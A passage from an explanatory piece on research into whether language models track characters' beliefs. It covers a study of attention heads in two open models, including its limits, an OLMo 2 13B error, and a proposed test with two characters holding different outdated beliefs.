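Sahin and colleagues studied two open models and three story templates, each with a single change and no beliefs about beliefs. They haven't tested whether the same heads matter in more varied stories, such as those from ExploreToM. The leading models of late 2026 are closed, and they often write out their reasoning before answering, which these experiments don't cover.

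The stories also have only two locations and one belief to track, so a signal that means "use the old value" is enough to answer correctly. But tracking beliefs requires knowing whose information is old, and a signal that isn't tied to a particular person could produce errors like the one OLMo 2 13B made about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has traced that error to particular heads.

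In a better test, Alice would leave while the truck is on Elm Avenue, and Ben would leave after it moves to Juniper Lane but before it moves to a third street. Both would then have outdated beliefs, but they would look for the truck on different streets. If copying a signal about Alice changed only the answer about Alice, we would have much better evidence that the model tracks what each person believes.
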